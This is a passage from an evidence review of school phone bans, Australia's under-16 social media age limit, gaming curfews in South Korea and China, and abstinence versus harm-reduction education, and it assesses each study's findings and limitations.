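The Norwegian results on mental health are more dramatic and harder to believe. Girls who had a phone ban throughout middle school had two to three fewer specialist appointments for psychological problems, about 60% below the earlier average of 3.4. Their visits to a family doctor for such problems fell by 29%. But the share of girls who saw a specialist at all did not change. The average therefore depends on how often girls already in treatment went back, and a few girls with many appointments could shift it considerably. Norwegian teenagers also use their phones most between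 7 and 9 in the evening, when school rules don't apply. A ban could still help by reducing conflict at school, but that seems unlikely to explain a 60% fall.

Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. *Smartphones and mental health*, a working paper on the phone bans that Australian states introduced at different times from 2020, estimates modest improvements, but Australia has only eight states and territories, too few to rule out chance with much confidence.

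A newer study followed 1,643 pupils aged 11 to 18 in southern Brazil from March to October 2025, the first school year of a national ban. *Banning Smartphone in School May Not Do Much for Mental Health* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that pupils at risk of problematic phone use had modestly fewer conduct problems by June, and that the improvement lasted until October. Their attention and emotional problems did not improve. Because the law took effect nationwide in January, the researchers had no measurements from before it and no unaffected schools for comparison. They can't tell whether the ban caused the improvement in conduct, nor whether emotional problems would have worsened without it.

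### Why the results differ

The table gives the test score results in standard deviations of individual pupils' scores, with the equivalent gain for a pupil in the middle of the distribution. It leaves out the study by Goodyear and colleagues because its comparison can't show the effect of a ban.

| Study | Pupils | Who decided | Effect (SD) | Percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beland and Murphy | England, age 16 | Each school | +0.07 | +2.8 |
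| Kessel and colleagues | Sweden, 9th grade | Each school | None, small gains ruled out | 0 |
| Beneito and Vicente-Chirivella | Spain, age 15 | Regional government | About +0.10 | +4.0 |
| Abrahamsson | Norway, age 16 | Each school | Girls +0.08, all pupils none | Girls +3.2, all pupils 0 |
| Lichand and colleagues | Rio de Janeiro, grades 6–9 | City | +0.06 | +2.4 |
| Shi and Villarroel | Chile, ages 13 and 15 | Mostly each teacher | None, gains above 0.03–0.06 ruled out | 0 |
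| Sungu and colleagues | India, higher education | Researchers, by lot | +0.086 | +3.4 |

The best-supported explanation is that some restrictions reduce phone use in class more than others. In England, only schools whose heads rated compliance above 4 on a seven-point scale saw clear gains. In Norway, girls' grade averages rose by 0.12 SD in schools that collected phones or told pupils to leave them at home, a larger rise than under looser rules. In Rio, the gains came mainly from schools whose principals said phone use had fallen. Well-run schools may have both obedient pupils and rising scores, which weakens each comparison. But all three support the explanation, and it also fits Chile, where phone use and scores both barely changed.

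A school's previous phone rule matters for the same reason, because a ban can only remove phone use that was already happening. *Mobile ban in Swedish schools is not effective* (2019), a news item from the Swedish research institute IFN, reports that Kessel and colleagues found no effect and gave as one reason that teachers may already have been keeping phones out of lessons before their schools adopted formal bans. In Rio, Lichand and colleagues estimated a larger gain when they counted only schools that had previously had no rule, but there were few of these, so the estimate is imprecise.

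Average scores did not rise in the American pouch schools, and the study was large enough to rule out gains as small as one-eighth of England's. Neither enforcement nor the earlier rules can explain the difference, because phone use in class fell substantially and most of the schools, like the English ones, moved from weak rules to a strict one.

Figlio's suggestion that American pupils switched to other devices could explain the difference. A pupil in Manchester who gave up a phone in 2007 probably had no laptop on the desk, and laptops were also rare in the Indian trial. The Swedish researchers say their schools had invested heavily in laptops and tablets, and that pupils also used phones for schoolwork. These details fit Figlio's suggestion, but with so few studies the pattern could be a coincidence.

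Changes in phones themselves don't explain the differences. English schools introduced most of their bans between 2005 and 2010, when over 80% of teenagers had a mobile but few had a smartphone. If bans helped more when phones were more distracting, the gains in recent American studies should be larger than those in England, but they are smaller.

The effect of phone bans does not vary consistently with age. English pupils gained at 16 but not clearly at 14, and American high schools did better than middle schools. In Rio, the gains were largest in grades 7 and 8. Lichand and colleagues suggest that 6th graders used phones too little for the ban to matter much and that the oldest pupils were harder to control. If so, age matters mainly because it affects how much pupils use their phones and whether they obey the ban.

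Low achievers gained most in England, Rio and India, and in Norway the gains were larger for girls whose fathers had less education. This is the most useful finding for schools, but it doesn't explain why the studies disagree. If it did, pupils at the American pouch schools, which had below-average scores, should have gained more than most. In Chile, Shi and Villarroel found that the effect didn't differ between high and low achievers.

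The gains don't seem to arise mainly because improving schools are the ones that adopt bans. If that were the main reason, gains would be larger where schools chose their own rules than where somebody else imposed them. But Rio and India, where schools or students had no choice, show gains about as large as England's, while the Swedish schools and the American pouch schools chose their bans and gained nothing on average. Energetic headteachers may still account for some of England's 0.07 SD gain, but not for the gains in Rio and India.

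The last possibility is that researchers and journals favour positive results. There are too few studies to run the usual statistical tests for this bias, but reviewers have found the evidence weak even without correcting for it. Campbell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 22 studies, most of them correlational, and called the evidence inconclusive. *Rapid Evidence Review on Mobile Phone use in Schools* (Crabtree, Burns and colleagues, 2026) found limited and inconsistent evidence on attainment.

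Researchers do release null results. Kessel and colleagues published theirs in an established education economics journal, and the pouch and Chilean studies have appeared as working papers. Selective emphasis within a paper is a more realistic worry, especially when researchers test many outcomes and subgroups. Allcott and colleagues chose their main outcomes in advance and found no average gain in scores. The abstract of the Norwegian discussion paper reports that girls' grades improved, while a footnote reports no effect on grades for pupils overall.

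## Age limits that platforms must enforce: social media and online games

An age limit on social media covers the whole day and every device, while a school phone ban covers about seven hours a day. Teachers can see whether pupils obey a phone ban, but the companies that enforce an age limit can't see the child. Australia introduced such a limit in December 2025. In the first few months, platforms closed a fair number of children's accounts, but children's use of the platforms fell much less. South Korea and China had already tried limits on online games, with similarly weak evidence that children played less.

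### How the Australian rule works

Since 10 December 2025, social media companies in Australia have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, considers that the rule covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Companies that don't comply face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children who keep an account and their parents face no penalty, but parents can't opt their children out. Messaging services such as WhatsApp and games such as Roblox are exempt.

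The law restricts only accounts, so a 13-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in, and neither she nor YouTube breaks any rule. Without an account, she can no longer post, comment or follow people.

Companies choose their own way to establish or estimate a user's age, which is called age assurance. They can ask for an identity document, estimate age from a selfie, or infer it from a user's language, login patterns and friends. Before the law took effect, eSafety told them that relying on the age users type in would not be enough.

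### The first three months

eSafety is evaluating the law itself, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as academic partner. It surveyed 4,121 children and one parent of each in November and December 2025, then returned to about a quarter of them in March and April 2026. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports on the 803 children in the second survey who were still aged 10 to 15. All the changes in the table except the first are statistically significant.

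| | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Uses social media at least daily | About 60% | About 60% |
| Has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Uses messaging at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Plays online video games daily | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Parent unaware of child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

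Account holding fell by 10 percentage points but use fell by only 4, because most of the children who no longer had an account kept using the platforms without one. In eSafety's data on individual children, about 13% of all the children had an account before the law and none afterwards. This included 10% who were still using a restricted platform and only 3% who had stopped. Another 5% had an account in the autumn that they hadn't had before the law.

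The largest fall was on YouTube, where the share with an account dropped from 33% to 23%. YouTube is one of the easiest platforms to use without logging in, and the share watching it did not fall measurably.

The evaluation has no untreated comparison group, because the law began everywhere on the same day and eSafety excluded children who had turned 16 from this analysis. Older children are more likely to have accounts, so without the law the share with accounts would probably have risen over those months. In that case, the law's true effect on accounts was larger than 10 points. But if the publicity made some children reluctant to admit to having an account, the true effect was smaller.

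The surveys also ran at different times of year, the first at the end of the Australian school year and into the summer holidays, and the second in term time. eSafety says this may be why children reported doing more homework in the second survey. The return to school could also explain some of the increase in messaging.

### Comparisons with older teenagers

Two other research teams used teenagers over 16 as a comparison group. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the law and 408 of them again three months later. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compared those just under 16 with those just over, on the reasoning that the two groups differ little except that the law covers only the younger one.

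The study's design is good, but it needed a far larger sample. Only 87 of the adolescents were close enough to 16 to count in the main estimate. That estimate suggests that the law cut the share using social media every day by 5 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from a 92-point cut to an 83-point rise, which rules out almost nothing. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*, took the study as evidence that "a simple ban is ineffective". The main estimate can't support that claim or its opposite.

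The simple before-and-after figures are more useful. Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. Barnes and colleagues did not subtract one change from the other, but doing so gives a fall of 18 percentage points among the younger group relative to the older one. For daily use of the restricted platforms alone, the fall is 8 points. Neither figure is reliable, because the older group had only about 100 adolescents, but together they suggest that the law may have had a moderate effect on 14- and 15-year-olds that the main analysis could not detect.

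For *Why Bans Fail*, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 507 teenagers aged 14 to 18 in March and April 2026. Among 14- and 15-year-olds, 64% had used a banned platform in the previous week, compared with 87% of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would have used the platforms at the same rate as the older one without the ban, about 26% of its would-be users (1 − 64/87) were complying.

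That assumption is doubtful because use rises with age, from 81% at 16 to 91% at 18. If 75% of the younger group would have used the platforms without the law, compliance was only 15%. If the comparison is instead with American teenagers of the same age, 97.5% of whom use the platforms, compliance was 35%.

The team surveyed 792 teenagers in June, and Max Planck Society's *Social media* reports that compliance had fallen to 6%. The share of 14- and 15-year-olds using a banned platform had risen from 64% to 92%. The team has since retitled its paper *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, and its abstract rounds the two compliance rates to 25% and 5%.

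Compliance probably fell, because it also dropped sharply among the 93 teenagers who answered both surveys, but the size of the fall is less certain. If the team calculated the June figure in the same way, use among older teenagers must have risen from 87% in March and April to about 98% in June. The law never applied to them, so something else must have raised the figure, perhaps a change in who took part. Barnes and colleagues had already found that 89% of 14- and 15-year-olds were using a restricted platform about three months after the law began, so the 64% figure may have been too low from the start. eSafety scheduled its own second follow-up for June and July, which should show which survey is more accurate.

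#### Why teenagers stay

Bursztyn and colleagues think peer pressure explains the low compliance. In a separate survey, they asked 328 teenagers what share of their peers would have to leave the platforms before they would leave too. The 14- and 15-year-olds said 68% on average, but believed that only 30% had left.

These answers imply that compliance can keep falling. When only 27% of teenagers are off the platforms, fewer than 27% are willing to stay off, so some go back. Their return leads others to go back too. The decline stops at about 15%, where the share of teenagers off the platforms equals the share willing to stay off when so few others do. In the June survey, half the teenagers said they had left at least one banned platform and later returned.

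The prediction that compliance would fall is more credible because it was made before the June survey. But the thresholds come from teenagers' answers to a hypothetical question, and they may not know what would make them leave. Teenagers with more friends on the platforms were also far more likely to use them (81% against 37%), but that may be only because teenagers choose friends like themselves.

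Status may matter too. In the survey, 44% of respondents said teenagers who comply are less popular than those who don't, and 5% said they are more popular. The team also reports that teenagers still using the platforms have about twice as many Instagram followers as those who aren't, but this is weak evidence because someone who has left Instagram would be expected to have fewer followers.

Bursztyn and colleagues argue for alternatives to a ban, such as apps that cap daily use, which 72% of under-16s said they would prefer. Leonardo Bursztyn runs a company that makes digital wellness tools, and his co-author Angela Duckworth advises it and owns shares in it. The paper discloses this and says the company had no role in the research.

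### Limits on online games in South Korea and China

South Korea and China gave games companies a similar duty, but the companies could check ages more reliably because players had to register with their national identity details. From November 2011, South Korea required companies to block under-16s from online games between midnight and 6am. Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents*, evaluated the rule using national surveys of secondary pupils and concluded that its effect on internet use was too small to matter in practice. Total internet use is an imprecise measure of the effect of a night-time gaming rule, but a large shift from gaming to sleep should still have reduced it noticeably.

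The rule mainly covered computer games, but children increasingly played on phones. They could also register with a parent's identity number. The government gave the move to mobile games as a reason for abolishing the rule, which ended in January 2022.

China limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days in 2019. In September 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8pm to 9pm, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle et al., 2023) tested the 2019 rule with records of about 7 billion hours of play. Heavy gaming did not fall after the rule began, and accounts became slightly more likely to play heavily.

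However, the records did not include players' ages, so adults' play could easily have hidden a drop in children's play. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time in its Chinese games in September 2020. If minors had halved their playing time, the total would have dropped by only about 3%.

Tencent also reported that the minors' share had fallen to 0.7% by September 2021, just after the stricter limit began. But the company can count only the accounts it knows belong to minors, so its figure misses children who play on a grandparent's account. The two sources have opposite weaknesses, and neither shows how much Chinese children actually play.

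### Where age limits fail

Most of the children who kept their accounts in Australia did not need to trick the platform. Of those who still had an account, 50% told eSafety that a platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and a further 18% said that a platform had checked and got it wrong. Among the children Barnes and colleagues surveyed, about two-thirds of under-16s on the platforms had faced an age check of some kind. Both findings can be true, because a child with three accounts may have faced a check on only one. The most common check was asking children to state their age, the method that eSafety had told companies not to rely on.

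Stricter checks may work better. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that access to pornographic websites in Britain fell by 30–50% after age checks began, though some users may have switched to a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Few children in Australia have done this. Only 7% of those who kept an account gave a VPN as a reason, though more would probably try one if the checks improved.

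False ages were the next most common explanation. Among children who still had an account, 37% said it listed them as 16 or over. Many of these false ages may predate the new law. Most platforms already had a minimum age of 13, so if a girl joined at 10 by claiming to be 13, her account would list her as 16 when she turned 13. Other children lied in the new age checks, and 12% got past them by methods such as make-up or someone else's identity document.

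Platforms can't easily detect a child using an adult's account. In the BMJ study by Barnes and colleagues, 29% of the 12- and 13-year-olds using restricted platforms did so through someone else's account, compared with 9% of those aged 14 and 15. In the first survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, about a quarter of the non-compliant teenagers said an adult or older sibling had helped them sign up again after they lost an account. A child using her mother's account may be worse off than before, because the platform treats her as an adult and can't apply its protections for teenagers.

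#### Substitution

The rise in daily messaging, from 41% to 52%, may not mean that children were replacing social media. If they were, messaging should have risen most among those who used social media less. eSafety found that boys cut back on social media, but messaging rose significantly only among girls, who used social media as often as before. The BMJ study also found that, among teenagers aged 16 and over, whom the law doesn't cover, more reported an increase in messaging than a decrease. Some may have followed younger friends to WhatsApp, but a seasonal change is at least as likely.

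Some children may have moved to other platforms. Use of Pinterest rose from 17% to 22%, and Reddit from 6% to 9%, even though Reddit is itself restricted. eSafety acknowledges that these could be ordinary fluctuations. Children's reported frequency of use of AI chatbots, assistants and companions did not change. In the BMJ study, more adolescents said they were spending less time with AI companions (23–40%, depending on age) than said they were spending more (8–12%). However, social media use fell so little that children had little extra time to spend on chatbots.

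#### Concealment

Among children who said they had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents did not know rose from 23% to 33%. The rise occurred only among parents of girls and parents of children aged 10 to 12. One parent wrote that a child had deleted the apps and then begun using them again "sneakily behind our backs". Other parents may have assumed that the law was working. eSafety also suggests that publicity before the law had made parents unusually alert during the first survey. Whatever the cause, the result is worrying because a girl whose parents think she isn't on Snapchat may find it harder to tell them when a stranger contacts her there.

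### Changing norms

Children's ideas of what is normal changed faster than their behaviour. In eSafety's surveys, the share of children who thought that most others their age use social media fell from 85% to 74%, and the share who thought that children without it were missing out fell from 43% to 36%. The share of parents who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed fell from 23% to 17%, most clearly among parents of children aged 10 to 12. The share of parents who worried that their own child would be left out stayed at about 28%.

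These changes could help a restriction work later, since teenagers who think fewer of their friends are online have less reason to stay. But eSafety notes that the changes may come from news coverage and conversations at school rather than from friends losing accounts. They may also not last, since 63% of teenagers in the June survey by Bursztyn and colleagues said more of their friends were using social media than a month earlier.

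Families' impressions of the law are also more favourable than the measured outcomes. The Family Online Safety Institute's survey *Australia Social Media Ban* reports that 58% of children and 62% of parents think the ban is helping children's mental health. eSafety found no change in children's sleep quality, self-esteem, distress or well-being, and 65% of children told it that the law had not affected them.

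### Does a badly enforced rule test the idea?

Defenders of age limits reply that Australia hasn't properly tried one. Matt Williams, a criminologist at Cardiff University, told the Science Media Centre that the BMJ study evaluates the policy as implemented, not a perfectly enforced ban. The Age Verification Providers Association's *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* makes the same argument more strongly, though its members would benefit from stricter checks. Amrit Kaur Purba, who wrote the journal's editorial, said that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one", according to Psychiatric News.

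The defenders are right that the unchanged mental health scores provide almost no evidence about whether leaving social media helps. Use of restricted platforms fell by only about 4 percentage points. Even if every child who stopped had gained half a standard deviation in well-being, the average would have risen by about 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small to detect in a survey of 803 children.

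They are only partly right about use. Such a law depends on companies to enforce it, so the weak start is evidence about the policy. Better age checks would catch children whom no platform has asked about their age, but not those who watch without logging in or use a sibling's account. About three-quarters of the children who lost every account were still using a restricted platform. Some of that use may be less harmful because they can no longer post or receive messages there, but eSafety has not yet compared these children with those who kept their accounts.

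In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 365 adolescents aged 10 to 15 in the six weeks before the law. Of those who used social media, 25% planned to stop, 34% to continue without an account, and 35% to get round the rule and keep their account. The rest were about to turn 16. Adolescents with more symptoms of anxiety or depression were no more likely to plan to comply, so the law may not reach those it was most meant to help. The study, published in late August, covered mostly urban and well-off families. The same team is now following adolescents' mental health over four surveys.

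Enforcement may become tougher. In late July, the government defended the law by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews. In August, it was considering stronger powers and penalties, while social media companies urged caution about the early data. In late October, EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reported that legal challenges to the rule were due to be heard in November.

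Barnes and colleagues suggest that the law may do most for children who have not yet started using social media, since delaying a habit is easier than breaking one. If so, the children to study would be those who were seven or eight when the law began, but none of these surveys included children under ten.

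## Teaching abstinence versus teaching harm reduction: sex, drugs and alcohol

Many children still use what school bans and age limits forbid, so it matters what adults teach them. Schools have tried two approaches to teaching about sex, drugs and alcohol. Abstinence-only education aims solely to keep young people from engaging in the behaviour at all. Harm reduction aims to make the behaviour less damaging for those who will do it anyway.

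Researchers have tested both approaches in large trials. Most abstinence-only programmes left pupils' behaviour unchanged. There is little sign that harm-reduction lessons encourage pupils to have sex or drink, which is the usual fear about them, and some have improved behaviour. Good evidence that either approach improves health is scarce, and the style of teaching seems to matter at least as much as the message.

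### Sex education

#### Abstinence programmes under federal rules

Starting in 1998, the US government gave states $50 million a year for lessons whose "exclusive purpose" was to teach the gains from abstaining from sex, and states had to add $37.5 million of their own. The federal definition of these lessons made marriage the expected standard for sexual activity. Teachers could discuss contraception only to stress how often it fails, as Santelli, Kantor and colleagues (2017) explain in *Abstinence-Only-Until-Marriage*.

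Congress also authorised an evaluation. Mathematica Policy Research, a research company, randomly chose which eligible children in Miami, Milwaukee, Clarksdale (Mississippi) and Powhatan (Virginia) could join the local programme. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs* gives the results. All four programmes were intensive, with more than 50 hours of contact, and the one in Milwaukee ran for two and a half hours after school every day for up to four years. The researchers surveyed 2,057 of the children four to six years after they enrolled, when their average age was about 16½.

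The programmes made no detectable difference to sexual behaviour. Over the past year, 56% of the programme group and 55% of the control group had abstained from sex. Among those who had ever had sex, both groups had started at the same average age, 14.9, and had similar numbers of partners. In both groups, 21% had had sex in the past year without always using a condom. The trial was big enough to detect a large increase in abstinence, but could have missed a gain of up to about 5 percentage points.

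Milwaukee's schools taught all pupils, including the control group, about abstinence and contraception from 5th grade, so the trial there measured what the programme added to ordinary lessons. Schools in Clarksdale and Powhatan taught much less, but the programmes had no clear effect on behaviour there either.

Pupils' knowledge and beliefs did change a little. Those in the programmes were slightly better at picking sexually transmitted diseases out of a list (69% right against 67%). They were also more likely to believe, wrongly, that condoms never prevent HIV (21% against 17%) or herpes and HPV (23% against 15%). The teaching did not lead to more unprotected sex, although critics had feared it would. There was no measurable benefit from the extra knowledge or harm from the false beliefs.

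#### Comprehensive teaching

The main alternative in American schools is comprehensive sex education, which covers condoms and other contraception and often recommends abstinence as the safest choice. *The Effectiveness of Group-Based Comprehensive Risk-Reduction and Abstinence Education Interventions* (Chin, Sipe and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 66 studies of comprehensive programmes and 23 of abstinence programmes. Comprehensive programmes had favourable effects on all seven outcomes, which were pregnancy, sexually transmitted infections and five behaviours, such as whether pupils were having sex, how many partners they had and how often they had unprotected sex. The results for abstinence programmes varied so much with study design and length of follow-up that the team drew no conclusion about them.

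Santelli and colleagues judge the same evidence more harshly. The abstinence programmes in the 2012 review seemed to reduce sexual activity, but the effect was statistically significant only in studies without random assignment. Families who sign up for an abstinence class probably differ from families who don't, so a programme that did nothing could easily produce this pattern. Santelli and colleagues also cite a review of 37 systematic reviews, which concluded that abstinence-only teaching did not improve sexual behaviour. They describe the 224 studies behind that review as randomised trials, but according to *What is best practice in sex and relationship education?* the review also accepted systematic reviews of weaker designs.

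They are not neutral, because they also object to abstinence-only teaching on human rights grounds, and one of them worked for Planned Parenthood, which campaigns for comprehensive sex education. But the government's own trial supports the same conclusion.

Santelli and colleagues explain why abstinence, which can't fail in theory, so often fails in practice. A girl who abstains won't get pregnant, but a lesson can give her only the intention to abstain. National survey data suggest that many American adolescents who intend to abstain don't manage it, and that many of them then have sex without contraception. The intention also has to last for years. Santelli and colleagues put the median age at which American women first have sex at 17.8 and the median age at which they marry at 26.5, so waiting for marriage would mean waiting nearly nine years longer. Phone bans likewise reduce phone use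 by less than their rules require.

#### An abstinence programme that worked

The best counter-example is a trial by Jemmott, Jemmott and Fong (2010), reported in *Efficacy of a Theory Based Abstinence-Only Intervention Over 24 Months*. The pupils were Black 12-year-olds at low-income urban schools. According to Blueprints, a register of prevention programmes, the researchers randomly assigned them to eight hours of abstinence lessons, eight hours of safer-sex lessons centred on condoms, eight or twelve hours combining the two, or eight hours on other health topics. The table shows the eight-hour groups' results two years later, using counts from *Abstinence-Only Education and Teen Pregnancy Rates*.

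| Lessons | Pupils | Still abstinent after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Abstinence only | 95 | 67% |
| Abstinence and safer sex | 97 | 59% |
| Other health topics | 88 | 53% |
| Safer sex only | 85 | 48% |

Only the abstinence-only lessons did significantly better than the lessons on other health topics. This is the fairest comparison between the two approaches, because the same trial randomly assigned pupils to lessons of equal length. But the groups were small, so although the abstinence group led the health group by 14 points, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 28 points. The abstinence group's lead over the combined lessons could be due to chance. None of the lessons changed how much unprotected sex pupils had.

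The trial also followed pupils for only two years, compared with four to six in the federal evaluation, so the effect may have faded later. NIMH's *Teaching Teens About Abstinence May Delay Sexual Activity, Reduce Risk Behaviors* says it was still unknown whether the lessons worked for other teenagers and when they affected pregnancies or infections.

The result also does not show that the federal programmes worked. Guttmacher Institute's *Review of New Study on a Theory-Based Abstinence Program* calls this the first randomised trial in which an abstinence-only programme succeeded, but notes that the programme was not the rigid abstinence-until-marriage kind that had received federal money. The trial is decent evidence that a well-designed course can persuade some 12-year-olds to wait a year or two. The value of a delay depends on its length. A commentary on mixed programmes, *Do Abstinence-Plus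 Interventions Reduce Sexual Risk Behavior among Youth?*, says a delay of three to six months has very little long-term value.

#### Pregnancies and infections

The evidence that lessons improve health is weaker than the evidence that they change behaviour. The Cochrane systematic review *School-based interventions for preventing HIV, sexually transmitted infections, and pregnancy in adolescents* (Mason-Jones et al., 2016) covered eight trials with 55,157 participants and found little evidence that lessons alone improve sexual and reproductive health. Incentives to stay in secondary school may reduce pregnancies, but the reviewers said more trials were needed to confirm this.

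This seems to contradict Chin and colleagues, who found that comprehensive teaching reduced both pregnancies and infections. One reason may be that their 2012 review included weaker evidence than randomised trials. Many of its outcomes were also self-reported, and pupils who have been taught about condoms may be more inclined to say they use them.

The Cochrane review also does not test comprehensive teaching alone. *Interventions to prevent unintended pregnancies among adolescents* describes the six trials in the review that counted pregnancies, three of them in sub-Saharan Africa. At least one tested a programme promoting abstinence until marriage, and another tested a programme that did not recommend contraception. Comprehensive lessons probably do make teenagers somewhat more careful, but nobody has shown convincingly that this lowers pregnancy rates.

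### Drug education and the limits of knowledge

Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or D.A.R.E., began in Los Angeles in 1983. Its original course sent a uniformed police officer into classes of 10- to 12-year-olds for 17 weekly lessons on drugs, resisting pressure, self-esteem and healthier ways to spend time. It aimed to keep pupils from using drugs at all. By 2007 more than three-quarters of American school districts had a D.A.R.E. programme.

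*Past and Future Directions of the D.A.R.E. Program* (Ringwalt, Greene and colleagues, 1994), a report for the US Justice Department, reviews eight evaluations of D.A.R.E., chosen from 18 because they had adequate comparison groups and measurements. Each covered roughly 500 to 2,000 pupils and tested them just after the course ended. The report also compares D.A.R.E. with 25 other programmes for the same grades. In the non-interactive programmes, teachers mostly presented information and tried to build self-esteem. In the interactive ones, pupils practised refusing drugs, worked in small groups and learned how many of their peers really used drugs. The table shows average effects in standard deviations, where positive numbers mean improvement.

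| Outcome | D.A.R.E. | Non-interactive programmes | Interactive programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about drugs | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Attitudes to drugs | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Social skills | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Use of alcohol, tobacco and marijuana | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

D.A.R.E. raised knowledge more than twice as much as the non-interactive programmes but did no more to reduce drug use. The interactive programmes raised knowledge only slightly more than D.A.R.E., and that difference could be due to chance, but they had three times its effect on drug use. If 20% of pupils would use one of these drugs without any lessons, D.A.R.E.'s effect of 0.06 SD would reduce that to about 18%, and the interactive programmes' effect of 0.18 SD would reduce it to about 15%. The most striking difference is in social skills, which suggests that practice in handling other people matters more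 than facts about drugs.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the interactive programmes. Most of them came from universities, whose researchers probably supervised the teaching closely, whereas police forces were already running D.A.R.E. on a large scale. The control groups in studies of D.A.R.E. may also have had more drug education of their own. Few 11-year-olds use drugs, so a programme has little room to reduce use by the end of the course.

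*A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review* (Pan and Bai, 2009) combined 20 studies of D.A.R.E., using the longest follow-up from each, up to ten years. The average effect was 0.05 SD on drug use and 0.10 SD on social skills, attitudes and similar outcomes. For the latter outcomes, studies with longer follow-ups and more rigorous statistics found smaller effects. In the study that followed pupils for ten years, those who had taken D.A.R.E. had very slightly worse results on drug use than those who hadn't.

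Two other meta-analyses had similar results. *How effective is drug abuse resistance education?* (Ennett, Tobler and colleagues, 1994) reported the 0.06 SD effect. Pan and Bai point out that four of its eight studies were annual reports for D.A.R.E. agencies, but that would be more likely to exaggerate the programme's effect than hide it. West and O'Neal's 2004 analysis looked only at drug use. Henry Barry, a physician who assessed it for family doctors, criticised it for not describing a search for unpublished studies or a check on study quality. He still accepted that D.A.R.E. doesn't work, and noted that a review by the US General Accounting Office had reached the same conclusion.

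D.A.R.E. stayed popular anyway. In a 1991–92 survey, school districts' drug prevention coordinators were more likely to rate D.A.R.E. than other programmes as very satisfactory, including for its effects on pupils. Teachers at American schools with phone pouches were similarly pleased with the policy, although it did not change test scores.

These results don't settle whether the current D.A.R.E. course works. In 2012 D.A.R.E.'s scientific advisers recommended replacing the old lessons with a programme called keepin' it REAL, and D.A.R.E. now reaches more than 1.2 million American pupils a year, according to *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum*. A similar programme in Brazil, PROERD, reaches about 40% of schools. *Implementation fidelity of a Brazilian drug use prevention program* cites an evaluation in which neither PROERD's 5th-grade course nor its 7th-grade course reduced drug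 use. The 7th-grade course seemed to make pupils more likely to intend to smoke and to accept marijuana.

### Alcohol lessons that expect some pupils to drink

Australia's School Health and Alcohol Harm Reduction Project (SHAHRP) was designed on the assumption that many teenagers will drink. Its lessons cover how much alcohol is in a drink, how to plan a night out, how to spot a risky situation and how to turn down a drink without losing face. The facts are meant to help pupils make those decisions, and the designers did not expect facts alone to change behaviour. *Drug education in victorian schools (DEVS)*, the plan for a later Australian trial, reports that SHAHRP pupils suffered 22.9% less alcohol-related harm than a comparison group. But the schools were not randomly assigned, so some of the difference could be due to the kind of school that took part.

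The stronger test was a randomised trial of 105 secondary schools in Northern Ireland and Scotland, reported by McKay, Agus and colleagues (2018) in *Steps Towards Alcohol Misuse Prevention Programme (STAMPP)*. Half the schools taught an adapted version of SHAHRP, and the rest continued their usual alcohol education, which was often very little. Pupils in the SHAHRP schools had six 40-minute lessons at age 12 or 13 and four more a year later. Their parents received an invitation to an evening about setting family rules on alcohol, followed by a leaflet.

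Just over 10,000 pupils answered the final survey, 33 months after the first and about a year after the programme ended. In the programme schools, 17% had drunk heavily at least once in the past month, compared with 26% in the other schools. Heavy drinking meant six units for boys, about three pints of weak beer, and four and a half for girls. By a standard conversion, the effect is about 0.28 SD, well above the 0.18 SD average for interactive drug programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of a combined classroom curriculum and parental intervention* puts the cost at £15 a pupil, while an estimate cited by Pan and Bai put D.A.R.E. at $100 or more.

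The number of harms that pupils suffered from their own drinking, such as hangovers and fights, did not fall significantly. The estimated reduction was 8%, with a confidence interval from a 22% reduction to a 5% increase, so SHAHRP's 22.9% reduction lies just outside it. It is odd that a harm-reduction programme did better on drinking than on the harms it is meant to prevent.

McKay and colleagues suggest that the benefits may appear later, since most pupils had suffered no harm by the final survey. Another possible explanation is that some pupils had learned which answers the researchers wanted. Pupils knew they had taken the course, as did their teachers and some of the researchers collecting the data. However, the effect on drinking was larger a year after the lessons than soon after them, which one would not expect if pupils were repeating a recently learned message.

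Missing data are a smaller concern. About a fifth of pupils did not complete the final survey, and the researchers tried four ways of handling the missing answers. The effect on heavy drinking disappeared only when they assumed that all the missing pupils in the programme schools drank heavily and none in the other schools did.

### Does teaching safer use lead to more use?

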